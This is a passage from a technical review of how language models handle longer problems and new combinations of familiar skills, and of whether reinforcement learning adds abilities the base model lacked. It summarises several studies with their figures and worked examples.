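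### Larger maps and deeper searches

The format of the written steps also affects extrapolation. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* fine-tuned models to find routes on grid maps, then tested them under various conditions, including larger maps. Reasoning that reproduced the steps of A-star, a standard search algorithm, was the most accurate on familiar kinds of maps, but reasoning that combined several text formats did best on unfamiliar ones. Models that read the map as text consistently beat those that read it as an image. A format chosen for its accuracy on familiar problems may therefore be the wrong one for longer problems.

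Whether problems are larger or smaller than those in training also matters. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) kept the rules of grid puzzles the same and changed only the size of the grids. Models trained on small grids scored 40 to 59 percentage points lower on large grids than models trained on large ones. When models trained on large grids were tested on small ones, the loss was at most 14 points, and one type of model improved.

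In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested full reasoning models on finding a route through a network from a list of its connections. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs to know which first move is right, with each round exploring one step further. On an older benchmark with an average lookahead below 2, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%. On new problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly at around 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches to choose from. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the larger o3 model scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more.

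Running out of tokens, the explanation raised in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, doesn't account for these failures. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits and tended to write less as the problems got harder. Rameshkumar and colleagues also tried networks with no branches, where a model only has to keep looking up the next connection, and accuracy still fell on long chains. When the connections were listed in the order of the route, however, every model was nearly perfect, so the hard part was evidently finding the right entry in a long, jumbled list.

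R1's written reasoning supports this. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no route existed, it had overlooked a connection it needed. Its later steps were usually consistent with the mistake. This looks a lot like ordinary error accumulation, which can also produce a sudden collapse. Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that the models are tightly bound to their training distribution, but they had no access to the training data, so their results don't establish that.

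To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers measured the lookahead between pairs of points in real networks. In one large knowledge graph, and in a pooled set of 24 other datasets, about 99% of pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less, which was within the models' range. But when the researchers expressed the networks as "if A then B" statements and asked for the next step in a proof, performance collapsed at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. In a collection of real mathematical proofs, about half had at least 16 lines and about a quarter had at least 32.

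The comparison with proofs is loose, because a line of a proof isn't a round of search, and many lines follow easily from the one before. The percentiles for networks also describe pairs of points, which may differ from the questions people ask. R1, o3-mini and o3 all date from 2025, so the thresholds have probably changed since.

### What helps

Some of the clearest evidence supports changing how a model writes its steps. Zhou and colleagues used their conjecture to redesign the input and the written steps for parity and addition, and transformers trained from scratch then extrapolated strongly on both. A badly chosen format made another task harder, so writing more steps is not enough by itself. *Recursive Decoding* had the model predict one move at a time and showed it the updated grid after each move, which raised accuracy on gSCAN's test of longer routes from about 2% to 84%. The model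 no longer had to count its moves, and each prediction resembled one from training. This method requires a source of the correct current state, which is easy to provide on a grid but harder in an open-ended problem.

Training on a related task can also help a model solve longer problems. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, alongside simpler versions of addition with numbers of up to 32 digits. Some of the models could then do full addition beyond 16 digits, but the results varied a lot with the models' random starting weights, and accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits.

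Another approach is to change the architecture to a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. It can therefore run a procedure that a fixed stack of layers can't. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better extrapolation than its baselines on tasks such as copying, parity and addition. The method trains the model to produce each answer after a number of repetitions that depends on the problem. That number is obvious for addition but isn't known in advance for most problems a reasoning model faces.

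Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. This design seems suited to long inputs, but the networks still need appropriate training data. An older type, the LSTM, did well across the 17 formal languages on which transformers had mixed results. However, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) finds that modern recurrent language models can also fail beyond their training length. It proposes that long inputs put the memory into states that never arose in training. Models trained on longer text extrapolated better.

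Having the model write and run a program is often the simplest way to solve a problem with a known algorithm. A loop in a program follows the same instructions on its ten-thousandth pass as on its first, so the model only has to get the code right. Rameshkumar and colleagues note that reasoning models can already write code that solves the puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking*. The researchers' own natural-language proofs are harder to handle this way, because a model must first translate every statement correctly, and a long list gives it many chances to miss one.

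## Combining familiar skills in new ways

A problem of familiar length can still be new if it combines familiar skills in a way not seen in training. Researchers tested neural networks on this long before language models could reason. In SCAN, a 2018 benchmark by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, a network translates short commands into actions. A network that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" may be tested on "jump twice", and the recurrent networks of the time often failed. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) represented the steps of procedures such as multiplication as graphs and found that transformers did worse as the graphs became more complex.

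Such failures depend heavily on the training data. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) describes transformers that learned to apply five simple functions in a row, writing out each intermediate result. After training on between 30 and 100 combinations, they handled 3,125 new ones almost perfectly. Transformers trained only on the separate functions could not combine them. Researchers have recently asked whether practising separate skills through reinforcement learning also makes a model better at tasks that combine them.

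### Tasks as graphs of skills

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, represent a task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from node A to node B means B needs A's output. A written solution can work through the nodes in any order, as long as each node comes after the nodes it depends on.

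The main example is a binary search tree, which stores numbers so that everything to the left of a number is smaller and everything to its right is larger. Suppose a model starts with an empty tree and has to insert 5, insert 2, insert 8, delete 2 and insert 3. The 5 goes at the top, with 2 on its left and 8 on its right. Deleting 2 leaves the left side empty, and 3 takes its place. The graph is a chain of five nodes, one per operation, because each operation acts on the tree the previous one produced.

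He and colleagues distinguish three shapes of graph. A *single-skill chain* repeats one skill, such as insertion, so the main difficulty is its length. A *multi-skill chain* mixes skills, such as insertion and deletion, so the model also has to pass one skill's output to another. In a *branch-merge graph*, the model does parts of the work separately and then combines them, so it has to find and use results from much earlier in its own text.

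The branch-merge task in their experiments is to build a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half and records a summary of each part, including the largest total of any unbroken run of numbers. For the list 2, −1, 3, −4, the best run in the left half totals 2 and the best in the right half totals 3. The best run overall, 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, crosses the middle. To find it, the model adds the left branch's best total ending at the middle (2 − 1 = 1) to the right branch's best total starting there (3).

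### Training on single skills or on combinations

He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One version practised single operations, such as one insertion into an existing tree. The other practised sequences of operations and earned a reward only if the final state was correct. The sequences covered five data structures, including arrays, trees and hash maps. In training, each structure started with 5 to 10 items, and a sequence had as many operations as items. The tests went up to 30.

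Training on composed tasks improved performance on both composed tasks and single operations. Training on single operations improved those operations, but on composed tasks it gave only small gains for single-skill chains and little or none for multi-skill chains. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on multi-skill chains. On segment trees, training on single operations barely helped, and accuracy on the full task quickly fell to near zero as the lists got longer. Training on composed tasks gave much higher accuracy, though it also dropped sharply with length.

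The comparison is not entirely fair to single-skill training. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, but each composed problem contained 5 to 10 operations, so the version trained on composed problems practised several times as many operations. On segment trees, the model could already do the separate operations almost perfectly, so nearly every attempt earned the same reward and the model could learn very little from single-skill training. This is a good practical reason to train on composed tasks, but it means the result partly reflects a missing training signal rather than a failure of single skills to transfer to composed problems.

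Composed training also helped on trees that were more or less lopsided than those in training, though the gains were smaller on very lopsided trees. It helped much less on tasks that needed a new skill, such as building a k-d tree, a search tree for points in two dimensions. This requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Training on ordinary search trees produced small gains on this task, while training directly on k-d trees produced much larger ones. Gains were also modest when the researchers presented the ordinary tree task as a story about patients booking appointments. This is more surprising, because the operations are the same and the model only has to recognise them.

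A pilot study made the same comparison on tool use, where a model has to turn requests into correct calls to Python functions. One version trained on 300 requests that needed a single call, and the other on 300 that needed several. Single-call training again transferred poorly to requests that needed several calls, while the other version did well on both kinds. However, these requests are a weak test of composition. A typical one is for the weather in several cities, where no call needs the output of another. The first version was rewarded only for single calls, so it may have learned to stop after one.

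### The coverage bound

He and colleagues explain the difficulty of going from single skills to composed tasks with an upper bound on the probability of failure:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single-skill training distribution. The coverage factor C measures how well that distribution covers the situations that come up during the composed task. In a chain, a situation is a skill together with its input, such as deleting 2 from a particular tree. Each situation's ratio is the expected number of times it comes up in a correct solution divided by its share of the single-skill problems, and C is the largest of these ratios.

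For a task with T steps, C is at least T, because the expected numbers add up to T while the shares add up to 1. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model's single-skill error rate is 0.5%. If each situation is as common in the single-skill problems as it is among the steps of the task, C is 20, and the model fails at most 10% of the time. If errors were independent, the failure rate would be almost the same, about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰).

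Now suppose that 20% of the steps involve a switch from one skill to another, but only 2% of the training problems resemble such a switch. A solution contains four switches on average, and 4/0.02 = 200, so C is at least 200. The bound is then at least 200 × 0.5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Despite its low average error rate, the model may be bad at switches. If it makes all its errors on them, it gets a quarter of them wrong and would fail about 68% of tasks with four independent switches.

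The bound also assumes that a model is as accurate on a step in the middle of a long task as on the same step by itself. The running-sum experiment showed that this is often false, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption makes their guarantee optimistic. For branch-merge graphs there may be no guarantee, because the model sometimes has to choose which of several available steps to do next, and single-skill problems never require that choice.

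Going from composed tasks to single skills is easier than the reverse because errors don't accumulate. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the task, a model that fails 10% of composed tasks can get at most 10% of first steps wrong. A model that corrects its own mistakes may exceed that limit, but the basic point seems right, since practice on a whole task includes practice on its parts.

As with the earlier bound on test loss, a large C doesn't prove that the model will fail. The bound is most useful as a guide to choosing training data, which should include both the individual skills and the transitions between them.

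### Learning to combine string functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The skills were functions that change a string, for example by reversing or repeating it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately, by training on its own correct answers to problems that included the function's definition. The later prompts, reproduced in a blog summary with the same title (2025), leave out the definitions and use meaningless names such as func_16, so the model had to remember what each function did.

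A problem's depth is the number of functions that must be applied in a row. Reinforcement learning on problems of depth 1 made the model better at single functions but did not teach it to combine them. When training included problems of depth 2, accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% at depth 3 and to about 15% at depth 4. If the model were equally accurate on each function, 30% at depth 3 would mean about 20% at depth 4, so most of the drop between those depths seems to come from errors accumulating over more functions.

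Training the model on its own correct solutions to the same depth-2 problems, without reinforcement learning, produced no comparable gain. He et al. found a similar difference. Models trained with supervision on step-by-step solutions did well on problems of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Accuracy fell less with reinforcement learning.

These results don't rule out teaching composition through supervised training. The transformers that handled 3,125 new combinations were trained without reinforcement learning. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned language models on texts that each displayed one or two language skills, and the models became better at writing texts that displayed three or four. Training on such combinations also helped with skills held back from training. Whether supervised training teaches composition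 probably depends on how varied the examples are and whether the solution format suits longer problems.

Yuan and colleagues also report that practice at combining string functions improved a model's performance on Countdown, provided the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills. This suggests the model learned something about combining skills that was not specific to strings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports less encouraging results on chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a lot if earlier supervised training had included chains of two parts, but not at all if the model had learned only the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

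A result in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two. The paper shows that rewarding correct answers makes a useful step more common only if the model already takes that step in some attempts. Suppose a model carries an intermediate result forward correctly in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in half of those attempts but only a tenth of the others. The step then appears in about 36% of the successful attempts, so training on success reinforces it. A model that has never combined skills may occasionally get a chain of two right, but almost never a chain of three to five, so training on the longer chains has little to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues' model had depth-2 problems to start from, and may also have seen many nested functions in pretraining. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

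*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that a model can learn new combinations of skills through reinforcement learning only if it already has the individual skills. Learning the individual skills seems necessary but not sufficient for combining them.

### Skills and the connections between them

Kong and colleagues extended the string experiment by varying how the functions fit together. A step might use only the previous result or join the results of two earlier steps, as in f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)). They call these patterns routing mechanisms and treat them as something a model has to learn separately from the functions. Their tasks had 24 functions and 10 routing mechanisms.

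The researchers first gave the model supervised training on worked solutions of depth 3. They then compared several kinds of further training by testing the model on new combinations of depth 4.

| Training | Accuracy at depth 4 |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 4.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on single skills | 14.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on depth-3 combinations | 42.6% |

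This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that training on composed problems works better than training on single skills. Here, both kinds of training used the same starting model and number of steps. Training only on depth-3 problems also made the model good at single functions, though it had never been trained on them separately.

The researchers then removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning data, and the model did worse on problems that used them. Adding back problems that used each of these functions on its own helped little with deeper combinations, but adding back combinations that included them restored much of the lost accuracy. The same experiment with a routing mechanism gave a similar result.

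The choice of supervised examples also mattered. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on new depth-3 combinations was 55% when the supervised stage had included every function, but 36% when it had left out four, even though reinforcement learning included those four. The model did best on new combinations when the two stages had no combinations in common. So supervised training seems most useful for introducing all the skills, and reinforcement learning for practising them in combinations that supervised training didn't cover.

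Kong and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a model that has learned the separate skills can handle a new combination of them if each connection in it has occurred somewhere in training. As with the coverage bound, the connections need coverage as well as the skills. But the proof assumes that training has correctly separated the skills from the ways of connecting them, which is hard to verify in a real language model.

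### Chaining existing mathematics problems

String functions are convenient for experiments but unlike the problems people want to solve. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) built longer problems by linking questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems. In one example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. The next question is about a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and its answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes. The final answer is the number of pages he writes in a year.

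Before training, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of linked pairs. If linking two problems added no difficulty, it would have solved about 69% of pairs. The researchers then trained the model first on single problems, then on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. They compared this curriculum with training on single problems alone, using the same amount of computing power.

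| Problems in the chain | Before training | After training on single problems | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

Motwani and colleagues separate two sources of failure. If p is the model's accuracy on a single problem and σ is how reliably it carries a result into the next one, its accuracy on a pair is p²σ. The figures in the table imply that σ was about 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.79 after the curriculum. Single-problem training raised p but not σ, whereas the curriculum mostly improved σ.

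This is strong evidence that the model gained something besides accuracy on the individual questions, but σ reflects more than the ability to keep track of results. Linking the questions also changes their numbers and produces some odd wording, which may make the later questions harder. Accuracy on pairs rose from 39% to 56% after only 200 training steps on 200 pairs, so the model may also have been getting used to the format.

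The order of training mattered a great deal. Training only on chains of five did not help with long chains, and mixing all lengths from the start made the model much worse on pairs. A model that solves 3.6% of long chains rarely earns a reward. If all the chains were equally hard, about three-quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. A theoretical analysis in *H1* concludes that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains directly on long chains, but not when it follows a curriculum. The analysis makes the considerable simplification that the model learns each length with separate parameters.

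The gains also extended to problems without an explicit chain. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1% (about 1.5 of 30 problems) to 10.5% (about 3), compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K. On GSM-Symbolic's harder variants, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 52.0%, compared with 47.6% after the ordinary training. Llama-3.2-3B, which is from a different model family, also improved.

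In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems. The model was soon solving about three-quarters of them on every attempt, so it could no longer learn anything from those. The researchers made these problems useful again by linking them as *R-Horizon* does, so that a number in one problem depends on the answer to another.

After training on pairs of problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters improved by 10 to 27 points. The chains of three had the same format as the training pairs, so these figures probably overstate the improvement in composition itself.

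Two further experiments help show what caused the improvement. The researchers measured average accuracy over six standard benchmarks, four in mathematics and two covering several subjects.

| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Linked pairs | 30.3% |
| The same pairs placed side by side, without a link | 24.8% |
| Linked pairs with the intermediate answer supplied | 28.0% |

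Longer prompts alone didn't help, and the benefit disappeared when the model no longer had to work out the intermediate answer. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer after a wrong intermediate one. Rewarding the final answer therefore also rewarded getting the first problem right, without anyone having to grade the steps.

Training on chains of three from the start was no better than training on pairs. But a curriculum of single problems, then pairs, then chains of three raised the average to 36.4%. Part of that gain may come from the additional training rather than the curriculum itself.

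### How far recombination can reach

A model that can reliably recombine familiar skills is far more useful than one that has memorised a large set of combinations, because a fixed set of skills can produce an enormous number of new problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses 21 string functions. The initial training data includes all 441 ordered pairs of these functions, but there are 194,481 possible chains of four and over 4 million chains of five. The 12,000 problems in *Composition-RL* can form about 144 million ordered pairs. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that the number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so training on each one separately is infeasible.

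The number of chains can be misleading, though, because many chains may do the same thing. The choice of skills can matter much more than how many there are. For example, chains that combine reversing the string ABCDEFGH with moving its first letter to the end can produce only 16 of the 40,320 possible orders, however long they are. If swapping the first two letters replaces reversal, chains can produce all 40,320.

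A model that only recombines familiar skills has no obvious limit on the problems it could solve, provided it has the right skills. Every computer program is a combination of a few basic operations, so a model that could combine such operations without error, and had enough memory, could in principle run any program.

In practice, errors accumulate, and building a missing skill from very basic operations may take far too many steps. Some skills also can't be built from the ones the model has. Swaps and rotations can't add a new letter to a string, for example, and a model can't recover the hidden definition of a function it never learned by reasoning alone. The weak results on k-d trees are consistent with these limits, as is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where a model solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations of programming skills but almost none that needed a qualitatively different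 solution.

Finding the right combination of skills is a separate difficulty that most of these experiments don't test, because they give the model the combination to carry out. The tree tasks list the operations in order, the string problems show which function to apply to which result, and the linked mathematics problems are already linked. If the model had to find which chain of five string functions turns one string into another, there would be more than 4 million candidates. Countdown is closer to that kind of problem because the model has to choose the expression itself, and Park and colleagues found that it does so less reliably when the expression has an unbalanced structure.

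## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

A model that improves through reinforcement learning may have gained an ability the base model lacked, or it may have become more likely to do something the base model already did occasionally. If reinforcement learning only ever has the second effect, the new problems a model can solve depend on what it learned in pretraining.

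Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, think that current reinforcement learning does little more than make models more reliable at solving problems the base model could already solve. Other researchers have trained models on artificial tasks and concluded that reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

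Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the reinforcement-learned versions were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two coding models and a model that solves mathematics problems that include pictures showed the same pattern.

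Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 if it makes the model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 95% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

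On the 2024 AIME, reinforcement learning does not seem to have added abilities the base model lacked. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions high probabilities, similar to those it gave its own more typical answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

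Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. So a model of this size could still improve at high k, and the metric could detect the improvement.

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds little at high k is stronger than the evidence that it takes something away. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, which produced pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the 821 test problems. Three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose average pass@256 fell by only 0.5 percentage points after ordinary reinforcement learning.

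### What the pass@k comparison assumes

The comparison treats a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning, so one objection is that base models benefit more from lucky guesses. Cai and colleagues cite studies that reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning by judging the reasoning as well as the answer. But luck probably doesn't explain the main result. When Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the trained model's rare successes, they found valid solutions about as often as for the base model. They also removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. The curves also crossed on code, where lucky guesses are rare.

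The claim that a solution was "already in" the base model makes sense only for a stated number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are few enough to be practical.

On long tasks, even 256 attempts may be far too few. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves a problem with 20 dependent steps on about 0.08% of attempts, so its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 18%. If training raises step accuracy to 95%, pass@1 rises to 36% and pass@256 to almost 100%. By the pass@k test, the model has gained a new ability, although it has learned no new kind of step.

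*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rise in pass@k after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the training added an ability, because the base model may have had the necessary knowledge but very rarely used it. One of the paper's base models never completed a long task in eight attempts, although a third of the planning patterns in its training data were good. Eight attempts is few, but the same problem arises at k = 256 once tasks are long enough.

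Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, it can put long problems within reach by making individual steps more reliable. It helps much less when a problem needs a step the model never takes.

### The edge of competence

Two other replies are that reinforcement learning needs to run for longer and that researchers have tested it on the wrong tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, prolonged reinforcement learning in ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) improved performance on artificial reasoning tasks on which base models do poorly. But longer training can't be enough by itself, because pass@256 kept falling during Yue and colleagues' run. The choice of task looks more important. Researchers report large gains on Yuan and colleagues' string functions and on the programming problems in DELTA, and pretraining data probably contains few examples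 of either.

Zhang and colleagues could test this directly because they knew everything their small models had learned from. The training data was 10 billion tokens of word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The tests included problems of the same length and two sets of longer problems. The base model solved problems with 11 to 14 operations in some of its 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

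The researchers then trained separate copies of the model with GRPO, each on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems of the pretraining length, every copy improved at pass@1 but none did at pass@128, where the base model was already close to the maximum. On longer problems, training with 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, and the largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains vanished when pretraining had already covered the training problems well or when those problems were far beyond the model's range.

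Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence. They recommend choosing problems that a model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k, and repeating the selection as the model improves, because problems that were once too hard will enter this range.

The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is good evidence of length extrapolation, because neither pretraining nor the later training on problems with 11 to 14 operations included problems that long. It is weaker evidence of a new skill, because the longer problems use the same arithmetic operations, and better accuracy on each step could account for much of the gain.

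Zhang and colleagues think their results reconcile the two positions. On this view, Yue and colleagues found no gain because pretraining already covers ordinary mathematics and coding well. That is plausible but doesn't fully explain the difference. Yue and colleagues' base model solved 67% of its training problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), although only 10% of its attempts succeeded. Many of those problems were therefore at the edge of the model's competence, yet pass@256 still fell after reinforcement learning.

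Repetition may be part of the reason. Training for 450 steps at 128 problems per step goes through 2,000 problems about 29 times, which could push a model towards a few favoured solutions. The problems are also hard in different ways, since a word problem with 14 operations needs more of the steps the model already performs, while a hard competition problem may need a different idea.

### How much pretraining exposure is enough

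In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems in two settings, varying the second setting's share of the data. The first setting included problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, while the second included only two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every length.

When the second setting was absent from pretraining or made up 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning did not produce transfer to that setting. At 1%, the models learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Their correct solutions to the harder problems often had structures unlike those they had learned in the first setting, so the models weren't simply reusing old solutions with the nouns changed.

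Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a "seed" to amplify, and that the seed can consist of very simple examples. At 1% of 10 billion tokens, the seed is 100 million tokens, which isn't tiny in absolute terms. The experiment doesn't show where between 0.1% and 1% the change occurs, or whether it depends on the examples' share of the data or on their number. A model with billions of parameters might need far fewer examples.

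Mid-training can add such examples later. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues trained models on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, with a fixed total computing budget. On problems of that length, pass@1 was highest when about 20% of the budget went to reinforcement learning and the rest to mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving most of the budget to reinforcement learning worked better, but some mid-training still helped. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points.

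### Why a model learns nothing from problems it always fails

The edge of competence follows largely from GRPO's scoring within groups. The algorithm converts each attempt's reward rᵢ, which is 1 or 0, into an advantage that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, as Cai and colleagues point out. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

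A group is therefore useful only if it contains both successes and failures. With eight attempts, this happens more than 99% of the time for a problem the model solves on half of its attempts, about 8% of the time for one it solves on 1% of attempts, and less than 1% of the time for one it solves on 0.1% of attempts.

A model can still improve on problems it always fails, because training on easier ones changes the same parameters. This is presumably how training on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped with problems that had 15 to 20. But some of the easier problems need to use the steps the harder ones require.

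Long tasks create another problem even when some attempts succeed. A single reward at the end applies to every action in the attempt, so training reinforces mistakes made in successful attempts and discourages good decisions made in failed ones. Men and colleagues found that GRPO's updates pointed in less consistent directions as the training tasks got longer.

### Teaching the separate skills first

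Developers can make a first success more likely by teaching the parts of a task before rewarding the whole. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* tests this using Qwen2.5-1.5B and invented biographies. Some questions require facts that the model memorised in training, some require facts from the prompt, and some require both. For example, to find the occupation of a chief editor's business partner, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt, then recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

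After supervised training on the two skills separately, models answered between 24% and 35% of combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar the question was. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled accuracy at every level of unfamiliarity. Models that had learned only one of the two skills gained much less.

By contrast, supervised training on about 181,000 combined questions produced 90% accuracy on familiar types of question but only 18% on questions involving a relationship that no training question had used. Reinforcement learning also added little to a model that started with this kind of training, and the gain over the version without reinforcement learning disappeared by about 32 attempts. For the model that first learned the separate skills, the gain remained at 512 attempts.

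This is some of the better evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen existing abilities, since the combined questions take only two to five steps and 512 attempts is a lot for a task that short. It also shows that a lack of successful attempts isn't the only obstacle. Models with a little supervised training on combined questions started with about the same accuracy as the model with both separate skills, yet reinforcement learning barely improved them. They apparently succeeded early on by recognising familiar types of question, so training had little of general use to reinforce.

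### Letting the model build its own examples

If no worked solutions exist for the harder problems, the model may be able to help produce them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, a model solves the parts of a problem, a fixed rule usually joins the answers, and the model trains on the result. It then repeats the process with larger problems. For example, the model might solve 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and the rule would join them into 1133 + 2244 = 3377.

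Small models trained this way went from adding numbers of at most 7 digits to adding numbers of up to 23 digits. Others started with a single room and learned to find routes through 13 connected rooms. Training the models on their own direct answers to the larger problems produced little or no such improvement on these tasks.

With this method, errors in the parts carry over into the whole. A navigation model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached 80.9% on larger maps, while one that began with 79.9% reached only 19.4%. The joining rule can also be wrong even if every part is right. For example, joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105 because the rule ignores the carry. The correct sum is 3405. Filtering out such cases restored progress on addition problems.

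The third weakness is that a joining rule may never produce some kinds of answer. In one task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule compared the longest run in each half and picked the longer one, so it was always wrong when a longer run crossed the middle. Accuracy on such cases fell towards zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer, with or without filtering.

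Even imperfect examples can give reinforcement learning a start. On chains of five string functions, a model trained directly with reinforcement learning never sampled a correct answer, so it received no reward. After brief supervised training on examples it had built itself, only 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with reinforcement learning and used half as many generated tokens. On Python programs that combined three functions, where direct reinforcement learning did produce correct answers, the final scores were almost the same with the supervised training (55.6%) as without it (54.3%), so the main benefit was less computation.

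As in most of the experiments on combining skills, the tasks came with instructions for dividing the problem into parts.

### Adding long examples or a teacher

Men and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained language models from scratch to study long tasks in artificial worlds, where a model has to make an item by combining others according to recipes it learned in pretraining. In one world, making a potion might take 15 turns, with each new ingredient depending on earlier ones. The researchers divided the tasks into short (1 to 5 steps), middle (6 to 8) and long (9 or more).

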